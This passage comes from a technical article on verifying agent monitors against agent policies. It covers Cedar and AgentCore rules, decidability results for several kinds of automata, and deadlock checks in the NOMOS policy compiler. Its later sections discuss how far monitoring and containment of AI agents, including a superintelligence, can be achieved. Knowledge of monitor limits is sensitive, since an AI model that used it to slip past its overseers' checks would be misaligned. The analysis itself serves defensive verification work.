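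AWS illustrates the toolkit with a photo-sharing service that splits one long rule into three shorter ones, one of which forbids access to private files. The comparison tool shows that the new set permits less than the old one, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. AWS says its analysis covers all possible scenarios and gives no false positives. Torlak's theorems support this claim for the translation, under the assumptions above.

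The same language, Cedar, is now used to control agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced a monitor that intercepts an agent's tool calls at a gateway and checks them against Cedar rules. Users can write the rules in English and have the service translate them. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning then identifies rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

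According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the service analyses a directly added rule together with all existing rules only when the mode is set to FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS. In IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS mode, it checks only that the rule fits the tools' schemas. Neither mode covers instructions that exist only in the agent's prompt, so an operator who wants to compare those with the monitor must first translate them into Cedar.

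AWS is also previewing a service, Greenlight. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's documents, and automated reasoning flags the ones that conflict. Teams can also see which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. This is AWS's description of its own product.

### The second refund

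Suppose the monitor caps refunds at 500 dollars a day, the agent's policy allows only full refunds, and a customer returns two orders of 300 dollars each. A check of a single refund finds no problem, because amount ≤ 500 and amount = 300 can both hold. The agent refunds the first order. Refunding the second would bring the day's total to 600 dollars, so the monitor blocks it, and the policy doesn't let the agent refund only the 200 dollars left under the cap.

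Adding the day's total *s* to the formula helps only a little. The conditions *s* + amount ≤ 500 and amount = 300 have a solution if *s* is 0 but not if *s* is 300. A solver can list the totals at which the agent would be stuck, but it can't determine which of them ever occur. It would report the same conflict for an agent that never handles more than one order a day.

Rules of this kind are already in use. AWS's open-source sandbox for agents, described in Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), can limit a payments service to 100 dollars a day. It uses Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events, such as how often something happened within a period or what a series of amounts adds up to. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS acknowledges Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support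 these conditions. AWS's documentation includes an example of such a rule submitted in the strict mode, but acceptance in that mode doesn't prove that the rules work together over a whole session.

A partial check is still possible. Before each decision, Dogwood turns a condition on history into an ordinary data field for Cedar. A modeller could let the solver choose any value for that field. The resulting model is an over-approximation, so it permits at least every trace the real rules permit. If the solver still finds no permitted refund, the conflict is real. If it finds one, the real history may rule that refund out, as it does for the second order.

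AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for these rules in AgentCore, warns about a conflict that checking requests one at a time would not reveal. One example rule permits an agent to sell shares only if it received an approval within the previous hour. If no rule permits the approval action, the service records each approval attempt as an error, so the condition never matches and the agent can never sell shares. A search of the product would find this conflict in the same way as the refund that nobody can start.

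The model also has to match how the monitor keeps its history. In AgentCore, each history belongs to one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a new session starts counting from zero. A cap of 500 dollars a day therefore works as a cap per session, and the second refund would go through in a new one. The model must also reflect whether the monitor counts transfers when they are requested or when they complete. In an example from AWS that InfoQ describes, an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once under a cap of 5,000. A monitor that adds up completed transfers has a total of zero at each check and allows all three, while one that adds up requests denies the third.

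The idea of analysing access rules together with a changing environment long predates these products. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) defined several such analyses in temporal logic and showed that they are decidable.

### Guards on transitions

A symbolic automaton has finitely many states, but its transitions carry guards instead of single actions. Massacci and Siahaan's automata modulo theory are an example. To build the product, a program pairs each transition of the monitor with each transition of the agent policy for the same tool and joins their guards with "and". An SMT solver then tests each combined guard, and the program drops the transition if no data can satisfy it. The program then searches the remaining product as before.

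Suppose the monitor permits refunds of up to 50 dollars without the customer's consent and up to 500 dollars with it, and the policy lets the agent refund an identified customer only if the amount is at least 100 dollars.

| Monitor, agent policy | Combined guard for *refund* | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| no consent, identified | amount ≤ 50 and amount ≥ 100 | dropped |
| consent held, identified | amount ≤ 500 and amount ≥ 100 | kept |

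A program that skipped the solver would keep both transitions and might report a refund without consent, even though no real amount allows one. Using the solver adds one query for each pair of transitions. At the speeds Torlak reports for Cedar, 10,000 queries would take roughly ten minutes.

These automata can't carry a value from one step to the next. A guard can require the recipient to be on a fixed list, but it can't require the recipient to be the customer whose record the agent opened earlier.

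### Remembering a name

Register automata add a fixed number of registers that can store values from actions to compare with other values later. In one of Ray's examples, the monitor stores the name of whoever authenticates and permits access only if the requester has that name.

There may be infinitely many names, but the automaton can test only whether two of them are equal, so its next step depends only on which values match. If the monitor and the policy have one register each and the proposed action contains one name, the three values can form five patterns: all three are equal, all three differ, or exactly one of the three pairs matches. A program can search these patterns together with the ordinary states, and the result is exact as long as a new name is always available.

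This search finds conflicts that checking a formula alone misses. Suppose the monitor forbids the employee who opened a case from approving the refund, while the agent's policy requires that employee's approval because they know the details. When the case opens, the monitor stores the employee's name in register *x* and the policy stores it in register *y*. An approval by *p* is permitted only if *p* ≠ *x* and *p* = *y*. These conditions alone can be satisfied, for example by *x* = Ann and *y* = *p* = Bob. But both registers receive the same name, so the search never reaches a pattern in which they differ, and nobody can approve the refund.

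### Counters that only rise

The search can find the problem with the second refund only if the product includes a counter for the day's payments. Within a single day, the search reaches two joint states.

| Paid today | Orders still open | Monitor permits | Agent policy permits | Jointly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | up to 500 | 300 | 300 |
| 300 | 1 | up to 200 | 300 | none |

The second row shows a deadlock. Allowing part payments would only postpone it, because the agent could pay 200 dollars towards the second order and would then be stuck with 100 dollars still owed. The shop has to raise the cap to at least 600 dollars or let the customer wait until the next day.

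In this example the cap keeps the counter small. Under other rules the counter can grow without limit, for example if the monitor requires human approval for each refund once more than 500 dollars have been refunded. But totals of 501 dollars and 50,000 dollars have the same effect under that rule, so the program can treat them as one value. In general, if *C* is the largest constant in any comparison with the counter, Ray replaces each value *n* with min(*n*, *C* + 1). For a limit of 500, that leaves 502 values. The replacement is exact because a counter that only rises stays above *C* once it has passed it.

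The check would fail if the monitor subtracted refunds that the bank reversed. Totals of 600 and 900 dollars are both over the limit, but a reversal of 200 dollars would bring only the first under it. Ray proves that no general check exists for policies with two counters that can fall as well as rise.

### Clocks and deadlines

If the shop lets the customer wait, the answer depends on time. Timed automata, which Alur and Dill introduced in the early 1990s, have clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and a guard can compare a clock with a whole number. The product has the clocks of both automata, and each of its transitions can occur only when both guards hold.

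Suppose the 500-dollar cap applies to any 24-hour period. Two refunds of 300 dollars must then be at least 24 hours apart. The monitor resets a clock *x* at the first refund and permits the second when *x* ≥ 24. The agent policy starts a clock *y* when the customer returns the goods and permits refunds only while *y* ≤ 12. Because *y* starts before *x*, it is always at least as large, so the second refund is impossible even though both guards would hold at *x* = 24 and *y* = 0.

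If the shop extends its deadline to 36 hours, the agent can pay both orders, but only if it pays the first within 12 hours of the return. If it waits 20 hours, *x* reaches 24 when *y* is 44, which is past the deadline. This 12-hour limit appears in neither rule, but a backward search from the finished states would reveal it.

A clock can take infinitely many values, so the search has to group those values into regions whose members behave alike. For a single clock with constants up to *c*, each whole number from 0 to *c* is a region, as is each gap between neighbouring whole numbers, and all values above *c* form one more. The total is 2*c* + 2 regions, or 50 for a limit of 24 hours.

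With several clocks, the order in which they reach their next whole number also matters. A guard might require *x* ≥ 2 and *y* < 3. If *x* is 1.6 and *y* is 2.3, waiting 0.4 hours satisfies it. If *x* is 1.3 and *y* is 2.6, *y* reaches 3 before *x* reaches 2, so the guard can't be satisfied without a reset. A region therefore records each clock's whole part up to its largest constant, which clocks are exactly at a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. For a clock beyond its largest constant, the region records only that it is beyond it.

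The number of regions is finite but grows exponentially with the number of clocks, and reachability is PSPACE-complete. Practical tools usually work with zones, which are larger sets of clock values described by bounds on the clocks and on their differences.

A cap over a moving period can need many clocks, because the monitor has to track when each recent payment drops out of the total. If the cap is 500 dollars and refunds are in whole dollars, up to 500 refunds can fit under it, so the model may need 500 clocks. If each refund is 300 dollars, only one fits, so the model needs only one clock. A cap per calendar day is much easier to check, since a counter and a date are enough to model it.

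### What Ray's theorem decides

Ray combines registers and counters in one class of rules and proves that a program can analyse it with polynomial memory. The class has strict limits:

- A rule set consists of separate components that each read every action, and it forbids an action if any component does. No guard may refer to more than one component.
- Registers can only store values and compare them for equality, and the supply of values is infinite.
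- A component may track each recipient, or another kind of key, separately. The same rules apply to every key, and an action may read and change only the data of the key it names.
- One further component may have a fixed number of counters that all actions share.
- Counters can only rise, either by a fixed amount or by the amount in the action. A guard may compare one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant but never with another counter.

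The ban on comparing counters is necessary because the difference between two rising counters can go up and down. Within these limits, a policy can still require authentication before access, cap the payments to each recipient, and forbid all messages after a user revokes permission. It can also set daily caps if a trusted clock stamps each payment with its date. Each combination of recipient and date then has its own total, which starts at zero, so no counter needs a reset.

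The theorem concerns whether a rule set ever forbids anything. Testing for this is useful for finding rules that have no effect, but it doesn't show whether two rule sets overlap. Both rule sets of the original refund desk pass because each forbids something, yet there is no first step that both permit.

The proof relies on the fact that a violation requires only one component to reject the trace. The others can read any trace, so the program can search each component alone. In a component that tracks recipients, it can also keep only the actions that name the first recipient whose rules the trace breaks. Ray backs up the proof with a program that compares the exact and simplified rules on small cases, with caps up to three and traces up to five steps, and describes this as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

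Overlap requires a trace that all components permit, so the check must run them together. The simplifications of counters and registers still work, because they preserve the outcome of every guard. Both sides must use the same simplified amount for the same call, or the monitor could approve a call for 200 dollars while the policy approves it for 300. If the rules don't track keys separately, the product then has finitely many states, and the earlier searches answer all five questions about it, still with polynomial memory. This follows from Ray's method, though it isn't part of the theorem. The refund-cap example fits this case as long as every order costs 300 dollars. A general rule that the refund must equal the order's total falls outside the class, because it compares two amounts.

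The reduction to a single recipient does not work here. Suppose the monitor permits one payment to each recipient, and the agent policy permits the agent to close the day's accounts only after ten payments. With ten recipients the agent can close the accounts, but a search that follows only one recipient would report that it never can. If no register stores a recipient, the program can instead count how many recipients are in each state, which turns the model into a Petri net. Whether a given action can ever become possible in a Petri net is decidable, but in the worst case the check needs memory exponential in the size of the net.

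## Policies for which no general check exists

A program could analyse the refund cap because the day's total only rises, but many ordinary rules use counts that also fall. A monitor may count the consents it holds, adding one when the customer agrees and subtracting one for each refund. An agent policy may count the returned items in a case and let the agent close the case only when none are left. If the monitor and the policy each have just one counter that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, no program can decide for every such pair whether both ever permit a given action together.

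### One counter on each side

The proof uses a very simple kind of computer, the two-counter machine, which Marvin Minsky studied in the 1960s. It has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, *x* and *y*, which hold whole numbers and start at zero. There are three kinds of instruction:

- add one to a counter and go to a given instruction,
- if a counter is zero, go to one given instruction; otherwise subtract one from it and go to another, and
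- halt.

Minsky proved that two-counter machines can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. A Turing machine's tape splits at the reading head into two stacks of symbols. Each stack can be stored as one large number whose last digit is the top symbol, so adding or removing a symbol means multiplying or dividing. A program can do this arithmetic with a third number as scratch space. The three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* fit into a single counter as 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, and the machine uses the other counter to update it. Turing had shown in the 1930s that no program can decide for every computation whether it ever halts, so none can decide this for every two-counter machine.

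We can divide such a machine between a monitor and an agent policy. The alphabet has seven actions: *incX*, *decX* and *zeroX* for the first counter, *incY*, *decY* and *zeroY* for the second, and *halt*.

The monitor has a single state and stores only *x*. It always permits *incX* and then adds one to *x*. It permits *decX* only if *x* is above zero, and then subtracts one. It permits *zeroX* only if *x* is zero. It always permits the other four actions, which leave *x* unchanged.

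The agent policy keeps *y*, and it has one state for each instruction, so it knows the program's order. It doesn't know *x*.

- At an instruction that adds one to a counter, it permits only the matching action.
- At an instruction that tests *y*, it permits *zeroY* if *y* is zero and *decY* if it is not.
- At an instruction that tests *x*, it permits both *zeroX* and *decX*, and moves to whichever instruction fits the action taken.
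- At the halt instruction, it permits only *halt*, which leads to the finished state.

After any number of shared actions, the joint state matches the machine, meaning that the agent policy is at the machine's current instruction and *x* and *y* have the machine's values. This is true at the start. If it is true at some point, exactly one action is jointly permitted, and it does what the machine does next. For an instruction that adds one or tests *y*, the agent policy permits only the correct action, and the monitor permits it too. For an instruction that tests *x*, the agent policy permits two actions and the monitor blocks the wrong one. So the joint state also matches the machine one step later.

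The monitor and the policy therefore share a trace that ends in *halt* if and only if the machine halts. A program that could decide reachability for every such pair could also decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which is impossible.

The following short program illustrates the construction. Instruction 1 adds one to *x*. Instruction 2 goes to instruction 4 if *x* is zero, and otherwise subtracts one from *x* and goes to instruction 3. Instruction 3 adds one to *y* and returns to instruction 2. Instruction 4 halts. The table omits the four actions that the monitor always permits.

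| Instruction | *x* | *y* | Monitor permits | Agent policy permits | Jointly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | incX, zeroX | incX | incX |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | incX, decX | zeroX, decX | decX |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | incX, zeroX | incY | incY |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | incX, zeroX | zeroX, decX | zeroX |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | incX, zeroX | halt | halt |

If instruction 3 returned to 1 instead, the agent would repeat *incX, decX, incY* forever. Since *y* would keep growing, no joint state would repeat, and the product search would never end.

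Small changes extend the proof to other questions about the pair. The product has only one run, so it is nonblocking exactly if the machine halts. If the monitor never permits *halt*, the run ends in a deadlock exactly if the machine halts. For inclusion, the monitor permits every action on the counters but checks the actions on *x*. It blocks *halt* until a wrong action on *x* occurs, and then permits everything. The machine halts exactly if the agent policy has a trace that this monitor blocks. Only the next-action question remains easy, because it depends only on the current values of *x* and *y*.

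Yet a program can fully analyse each side alone. Suppose an automaton with one counter and *n* states reaches some state after its counter has climbed far above *n*² and come down again. Each height the counter passes has a pair of states, the automaton's state when the counter last passes that height before the peak and its state when the counter first passes it afterwards. There are only *n*² possible pairs, so two heights must have the same one. Cutting out the stretches between those heights, on both sides of the peak, gives a run with a lower peak that ends in the same state. If the run ends with the counter still high, a similar cut on the way up is enough. The program therefore only needs to search counter values up to about *n*² + *n*. Two suppliers could each verify their own rules completely, even though no general method exists for checking the two sets of rules together.

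Ray proves a related result with both counters in one rule set. His automaton also has one state per instruction, but it needs only two actions, *tick* and *safe*. Each *tick* executes one instruction, and the halt instruction is the forbidden state. The action *safe* leads to a state where everything stays permitted, so the agent always has a permitted action. The rules forbid some trace if and only if the machine halts. No tool can therefore decide, for every rule set of this kind, whether the rules ever block anything. In Ray's version, *tick* can stand for any instruction because one automaton has access to both counters. When the counters are on different sides, the two policies share only the trace, so each action has to name the operation it performs.

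### Counters without a test for zero

Much of the difficulty comes from testing whether a counter is zero. The rule "refund only if you hold a consent" needs a counter that can decrease, but "close the case only if no consent is left over" also needs a zero test. Without zero tests, the product is a Petri net, like the one for the payments to ten recipients, and an algorithm can always decide whether an action is reachable.

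This works because an extra consent never takes away a permitted action. The program can therefore work backwards from the action to find the smallest counts from which the agent can reach it. The search ends because a set of combinations must be finite if none of them is at least as large as another in every count. Reinhardt showed that the problem stays decidable if a single counter has a zero test, so it helps if only one of the two rule sets contains such a test.

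Requiring exact counts at the end makes the check much harder to compute. If a case is finished only when no consents remain, the check is still decidable, but researchers proved in 2021 that its worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

An operator can often avoid the problem by limiting the counts. If no case has more than 20 items, each counter needs only 21 values, and the product is finite again. The result then holds only for cases within that limit.

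### Nested tasks

An agent may open one subtask inside another and have to return from them in reverse order. A finite automaton can't track nesting of unlimited depth, but a pushdown automaton can, because it adds an entry to a stack when a subtask opens and removes the top entry when the subtask ends.

If the agent policy has a stack and the monitor is finite, their product is an automaton with one stack and finitely many control states, one for each pair of states. The stack can grow without limit, so the program can't list every joint state. Instead, it computes summaries, each recording that the automaton can start in control state *s* with entry *e* on top of the stack, remove *e*, and end in control state *t*. The program starts with the single steps that remove an entry, then combines summaries to find more. For example, if the automaton puts *f* on top of *e*, the program can combine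 a summary for removing *f* with one for removing *e*. There are finitely many summaries, so this process ends, and it takes polynomial time. The program can then treat each completed subtask as a single step when it searches for the action.

The problem is undecidable when the monitor and the policy each have their own stack. A counter is a stack whose entries are all identical, so the proof above covers this case too.

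In 2004, Alur and Madhusudan identified an exception, visibly pushdown automata, in which the action alone determines whether an automaton adds a stack entry, removes one or leaves the stack unchanged. If *open subtask* adds an entry on both sides and *return* removes one on both sides, the two stacks always have the same height, so the product can store their entries as pairs on a single stack. The counter proof does not apply to these automata because *incX* changes the monitor's counter but not the agent policy's. A similar mismatch arises if the monitor tracks nested subtasks while the agent policy tracks nested file locks.

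### Clocks and running costs

For timed automata, the regions described earlier make overlap decidable, but inclusion is undecidable if the monitor is nondeterministic. Such a monitor can have many possible runs on one trace, each starting a clock at a different moment and checking what happens exactly one hour later, and it permits the trace if any run succeeds. Suppose a trace records a machine's computation, one step per hour, so that each hour has to repeat the pattern of the last with one small change. The monitor can permit every record that contains an error, because one of its runs starts the clock at the right moment to detect it. If the monitor permits everything except error-free records that end with the machine halting, an agent policy that permits everything is included exactly if the machine never halts. If the monitor is deterministic, the program can build its complement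 and test inclusion as it does for finite automata.

Hybrid automata generalize timed automata by letting quantities change at different rates. Suppose an agent rents cloud machines that cost 2 or 5 dollars an hour. Whether it can finish within a fixed budget is decidable, because a program can compute the lowest cost at which a timed automaton can finish. The total never falls, so if it is under the cap at the end, it was under the cap throughout. But if rules can test the running total to decide what happens next, the total can act as a computer's memory. Reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, and even for automata that combine clocks with one variable that has two possible rates. It is decidable for a class in which a variable must be reset whenever its rate changes. The running total doesn't fit that class, because it isn't reset when the agent switches to a machine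 with a different price.

### Agents that hand out permissions

Unlimited numbers also appear when a system can create new users or agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman analysed this problem for operating systems in 1976. They described permissions by an access matrix, which has a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it may act on, and a set of rights in each cell. Each command that changes the matrix first checks that certain cells contain certain rights, and may then add or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. Harrison and his colleagues asked whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

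No program can decide, for every set of commands, whether a given right can ever appear in the access matrix. The proof uses the matrix to represent a Turing machine's tape. Each user represents a tape cell, a right that the user holds over itself represents the symbol in that cell, and another right links each user to the next. Commands carry out the machine's moves, and creating a user lengthens the tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

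Agents that create sub-agents and pass on some of their tool permissions raise the same question. An operator can look up in the matrix whether a sub-agent may currently call *refund*, but there is no general way to tell whether some chain of delegations could ever give it that right. The question is decidable if nobody can create new rows or columns, or if each command makes only a single change. An operator could also make the question decidable by capping the number of sub-agents, which keeps the matrix finite.

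### Monitors that are programs

Some monitors are ordinary code. Suppose a monitor runs some program *P* whenever the agent proposes a refund, and permits the refund once *P* finishes. If the agent's policy permits only *refund*, the two permit an action together if and only if *P* halts. No general check can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so none can answer even the next-action question for all such monitors.

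Rice's theorem (1953) covers all such questions about what programs compute. A property of this kind is decidable only if every program has it or none does. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) restates the theorem for the traces of actions that programs perform. Restricting the format of programs doesn't help if they can still compute the same things, but it helps to accept only programs with a running-time limit that can be calculated from their text, because the checker can then run them to the end.

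Language-model agents often write programs and run them. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study a simple agent that asks a computer to run a program *p* on the user's input and, if *p* finishes, asks it to run a dangerous program. If *p* is general enough, no algorithm can decide for every input whether this fixed agent will make the dangerous request. Limiting the agent to approved tools doesn't remove this problem if one of them is an interpreter, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data.

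In the table of results, "overlap" means the monitor and the policy permit a shared trace ending in a given action, and "yes" means a program can always decide the question.

| Model | Overlap | Inclusion | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | yes | yes | polynomial time for two deterministic automata; PSPACE-complete for any number |
| Timed automata | yes | no, unless the monitor is deterministic | PSPACE-complete where decidable |
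| Agent policy with a stack, finite monitor | yes | yes | polynomial time if the monitor is deterministic |
| Visibly pushdown automata that add and remove entries together | yes | yes | polynomial time for overlap; exponential time for inclusion if the monitor is nondeterministic |
| Petri nets | yes | no, unless the monitor is deterministic | exponential memory for overlap |
| One counter with a zero test on each side | no | no | – |
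| A separate stack on each side | no | no | – |
| Hybrid automata | no | no | – |
| Access matrix with creation | no | no | – |
| Arbitrary programs | no | no | – |

### What a checker can still do

"No" in the table means that no single program answers correctly for every pair, but many pairs are still easy to check. In the altered counter program, where instruction 3 returns to 1, *x* is always 1 when the machine reaches instruction 2. The machine therefore never jumps to instruction 4, and *halt* is unreachable however large *y* becomes. A checker can search for arguments like this one and for a shared trace at the same time, and stop when it finds either.

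If a shared trace exists, the checker will eventually find it by listing all traces in order of length and testing whether the monitor and the policy both permit each one. (The checker must be able to test a single step, which it can for every model in the table except arbitrary programs.) If no shared trace exists, the search never ends. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, finds this kind of asymmetry for an agent's programs. Running a program can prove that it performs a forbidden operation, but no method with finite evidence can clear every program that never does. For a rule that the program must answer every request, finite evidence can't identify all the programs that comply or all those that don't.

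The same distinction applies to a monitor and an agent policy. A finite trace can prove that an action is reachable, that the product has a deadlock, or that inclusion fails. Nonblocking is more like the rule about answering every request, because each of possibly infinitely many joint states needs its own way to finish. For the harder models, there may be no finite proof either way of whether the product is nonblocking.

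Some individual cases depend on open problems in mathematics. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸.

#### Checking one step at a time

A monitor can enforce rules that no program can analyse in advance. For Ray's two-counter automaton, for example, the monitor stores the current instruction and the two counters, computes where the next action would lead, and blocks the action if it leads to the forbidden state. It can do this without determining whether the agent could ever reach that state.

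Ray uses the same method to prove one half of his Theorem 1, the result about which safety properties a monitor can enforce. His proof also shows why a monitor can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, it forbids some infinite trace whose every finite beginning also begins a permitted trace. A monitor that never interferes with permitted traces has to allow each step of this trace, because the trace could still turn out to be permitted, and so it allows the whole forbidden trace.

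When the monitor and the agent's policy each have one counter, software can check at any moment whether the agent has an action that both permit. It can also search a fixed number of steps ahead for a deadlock, but no general method can determine whether one will occur after those steps.

Checking each step is harder when the action is "run this program". Franco and Gershenson show that no monitor can block all the programs that behave like a given dangerous one and no others. The monitor can still check the individual operations that the program attempts, if they pass through it.

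#### Time limits and incomplete lists

A time limit makes these questions decidable, since a checker can run the program until the time is up. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. One can write a program that runs the checker on itself and, if the checker finishes well before the limit, does the opposite of what it predicted. Checking beforehand can therefore take about as much computation as running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. This is a worst case, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless somebody constructs them.

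Franco and Gershenson prove a similar result for agents with a limited context, limited tool outputs and tools that always stop. An algorithm can then decide whether the agent ever makes a dangerous request, if the algorithm can recognise a dangerous program. The problem is PSPACE-complete, and removing any one of those limits makes it undecidable again.

A checker can also permit only the programs it can prove safe, without deciding every case, but it will then block some harmless ones. For any such checker with a description of *n* bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about *n* bits that the checker never approves. The program searches for the checker's approval of itself and would perform the forbidden operation if it found one. A correct checker never approves it, so the program never performs the operation. Few operators would need that program. They need a list that includes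 everything the agent must be able to do and nothing forbidden, and Pérez-Acle shows that this is sometimes possible even when exactly separating all safe programs from unsafe ones is not.

### Is containing a superintelligence impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) made the best-known use of these results in AI safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a machine far more intelligent than any human, and ask whether a procedure could block a program *R* with input *D* if running it would harm humans, and permit it otherwise.

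For any program *T* with input *I*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an operation called HarmHumans. The new program harms humans if and only if *T* halts, so a procedure that always recognised harmful programs would solve the halting problem. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

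In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge argues that engineers need to predict particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

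Considering only one particular program doesn't by itself make the question decidable. Franco and Gershenson's agent is one such program, and its behaviour across all inputs is still undecidable. The proof doesn't apply to a system that can't run arbitrary programs, but many current agents are useful partly because they can write and run code. A strict time limit on that code would also make the question decidable, though answering it might still take a lot of computation.

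Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change need general programming languages and input from the whole world, so restricted programs would be no use for them. Neither they nor CSER, which holds that a very capable AI could do without arbitrary subroutines, offers a proof, and computability theory can't settle which of them is right.

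The procedure that the theorem rules out, one that blocks every harmful program and no harmless one, also does more than safety requires. Safety requires only that no harmful program gets through, and a computable procedure can ensure this by permitting only programs with a proof of safety. The halting proof also represents harm by a single labelled operation, which a monitor could block when the program attempts it, without predicting anything. Harm in the real world has no such label, since an email or a payment may be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. The hard part for a monitor is therefore recognising harm, which the halting proof doesn't address.

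Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, favour building systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each output, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever unless its designer limits the number of rounds. They stress that halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned. They also propose a filter that tests each output with a "judge" function and replaces any that fail with an acceptable default. Every output of the filtered system therefore passes the test, but someone still has to write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty.

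## Checks on the rules given to language-model agents

Most rules for customer-service agents simply require one step before another or cap a number, so they are much simpler than the rules that no program can analyse. But they are usually written in prose, and someone has to translate them before a program can enforce them. Several research groups now use language models to do this, but the translation can introduce conflicts that were not in the original policy.

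Yu and colleagues at the company Corners counted such conflicts. Their compiler, NOMOS, turns a written policy into rules for a monitor and checks each rule before the monitor uses it. They tried it on the airline and retail rulebooks of τ²-bench. Their paper is a preprint. The company has released the finished rules and the reports on rejected ones but not the compiler, so outsiders can inspect the results but can't repeat the translation.

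### How a sentence becomes a rule

The compiler splits the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. A rule has five parts:

- an identifier,
- a type, which is either "forbidden" or "precondition",
- the tools it guards,
- a condition, and
- the sentence of the policy it came from.

A forbidden rule blocks its tools while its condition holds, and a precondition rule blocks them until its condition holds. If the monitor lacks the fact needed to check the condition, a precondition rule blocks the call, while a forbidden rule lets it through.

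The model has to choose conditions from a list that people prepared beforehand, with 34 entries for three τ²-bench domains, such as "the user has confirmed" or "the cabin is basic economy". For each condition, the Enable table lists the tools that can lift the block, for instance by authenticating the customer, and the Reads table lists the arguments of a call that the condition refers to. With these tables, each check only compares sets of names, so it takes milliseconds and needs no solver.

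A rule that requires authentication can be described as an automaton with two states. It blocks the guarded tools in the "not authenticated" state and permits them in the "authenticated" state. The Enable table lists the actions that move it from the first state to the second.

### A rule that blocked authentication until after authentication

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no retail conversation could have got past the first step.

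The self-blocking check catches this mistake. If a rule guards the tools in *T*, and the tools in *E* can lift its block, the compiler removes from *T* every tool that is also in *E*. The repaired authentication rule guards ten tools and no longer blocks the two lookups.

A related check rejects a rule if *E* is not empty but the agent has none of the tools in it. The airline agent has no authentication tool, so a rule that requires authentication for a tool would block that tool forever. The check is still needed when a more capable model translates the policy. Yu and colleagues also had a larger commercial model translate the airline policy, and one of the 15 rules it produced required authentication for all 14 airline tools. That rule would have blocked every call if the monitor had not dropped it when loading the rules.

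The compiler found these defects in the candidates from its own, smaller model:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tools that could lift its block | 0 | 4 |
| No available tool could lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| Rule requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Condition refers to an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
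| Rule guards "all tools" and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The table counts candidates, most of which were duplicates, so there were fewer distinct mistakes than it shows. The model translates each policy five times, and the four retail deadlocks may be one mistake that it made four times. The compiler keeps only the rules that a majority of the translations contain. After repairs, rejections and merging, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

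Yu and colleagues sampled a new set of candidate rules with the checks switched off. Of the rules that were accepted, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could not work. When they switched off only the self-blocking check, the authentication deadlock reappeared. The majority vote doesn't help against mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Two rules that block each other

The self-blocking check examines one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass the check and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would lift the other's block. They wrote a file with two such rules, using conditions from their own list, and the monitor loaded it without reporting a problem.

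The original refund desk shows the same problem when its rules are written in this format.

| Rule | Guards | Tool that lifts the block |
|---|---|---|
| Consent first | lookup, refund | consent |
| Identification first | consent, refund | lookup |

Both rules pass because neither blocks the tool that lifts its own restriction, and both tools exist. A search of the product still finds a deadlock at the start, where the first rule permits only *consent* and the second permits only *lookup*.

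This search would take little compute for rule sets of the size the compiler produces. Even if each of the ten airline rules needed its own yes-or-no state, the product would have at most 1,024 joint states. Several of the rules need no state because they depend only on the details of a booking, such as the number of passengers.

If blocks never return once the agent has lifted them, there is an even faster method.

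1. Mark every tool that no rule guards.
2. Lift every block that a marked tool can lift.
3. Mark every tool that has no blocks left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The agent can never use a tool that is still unmarked.

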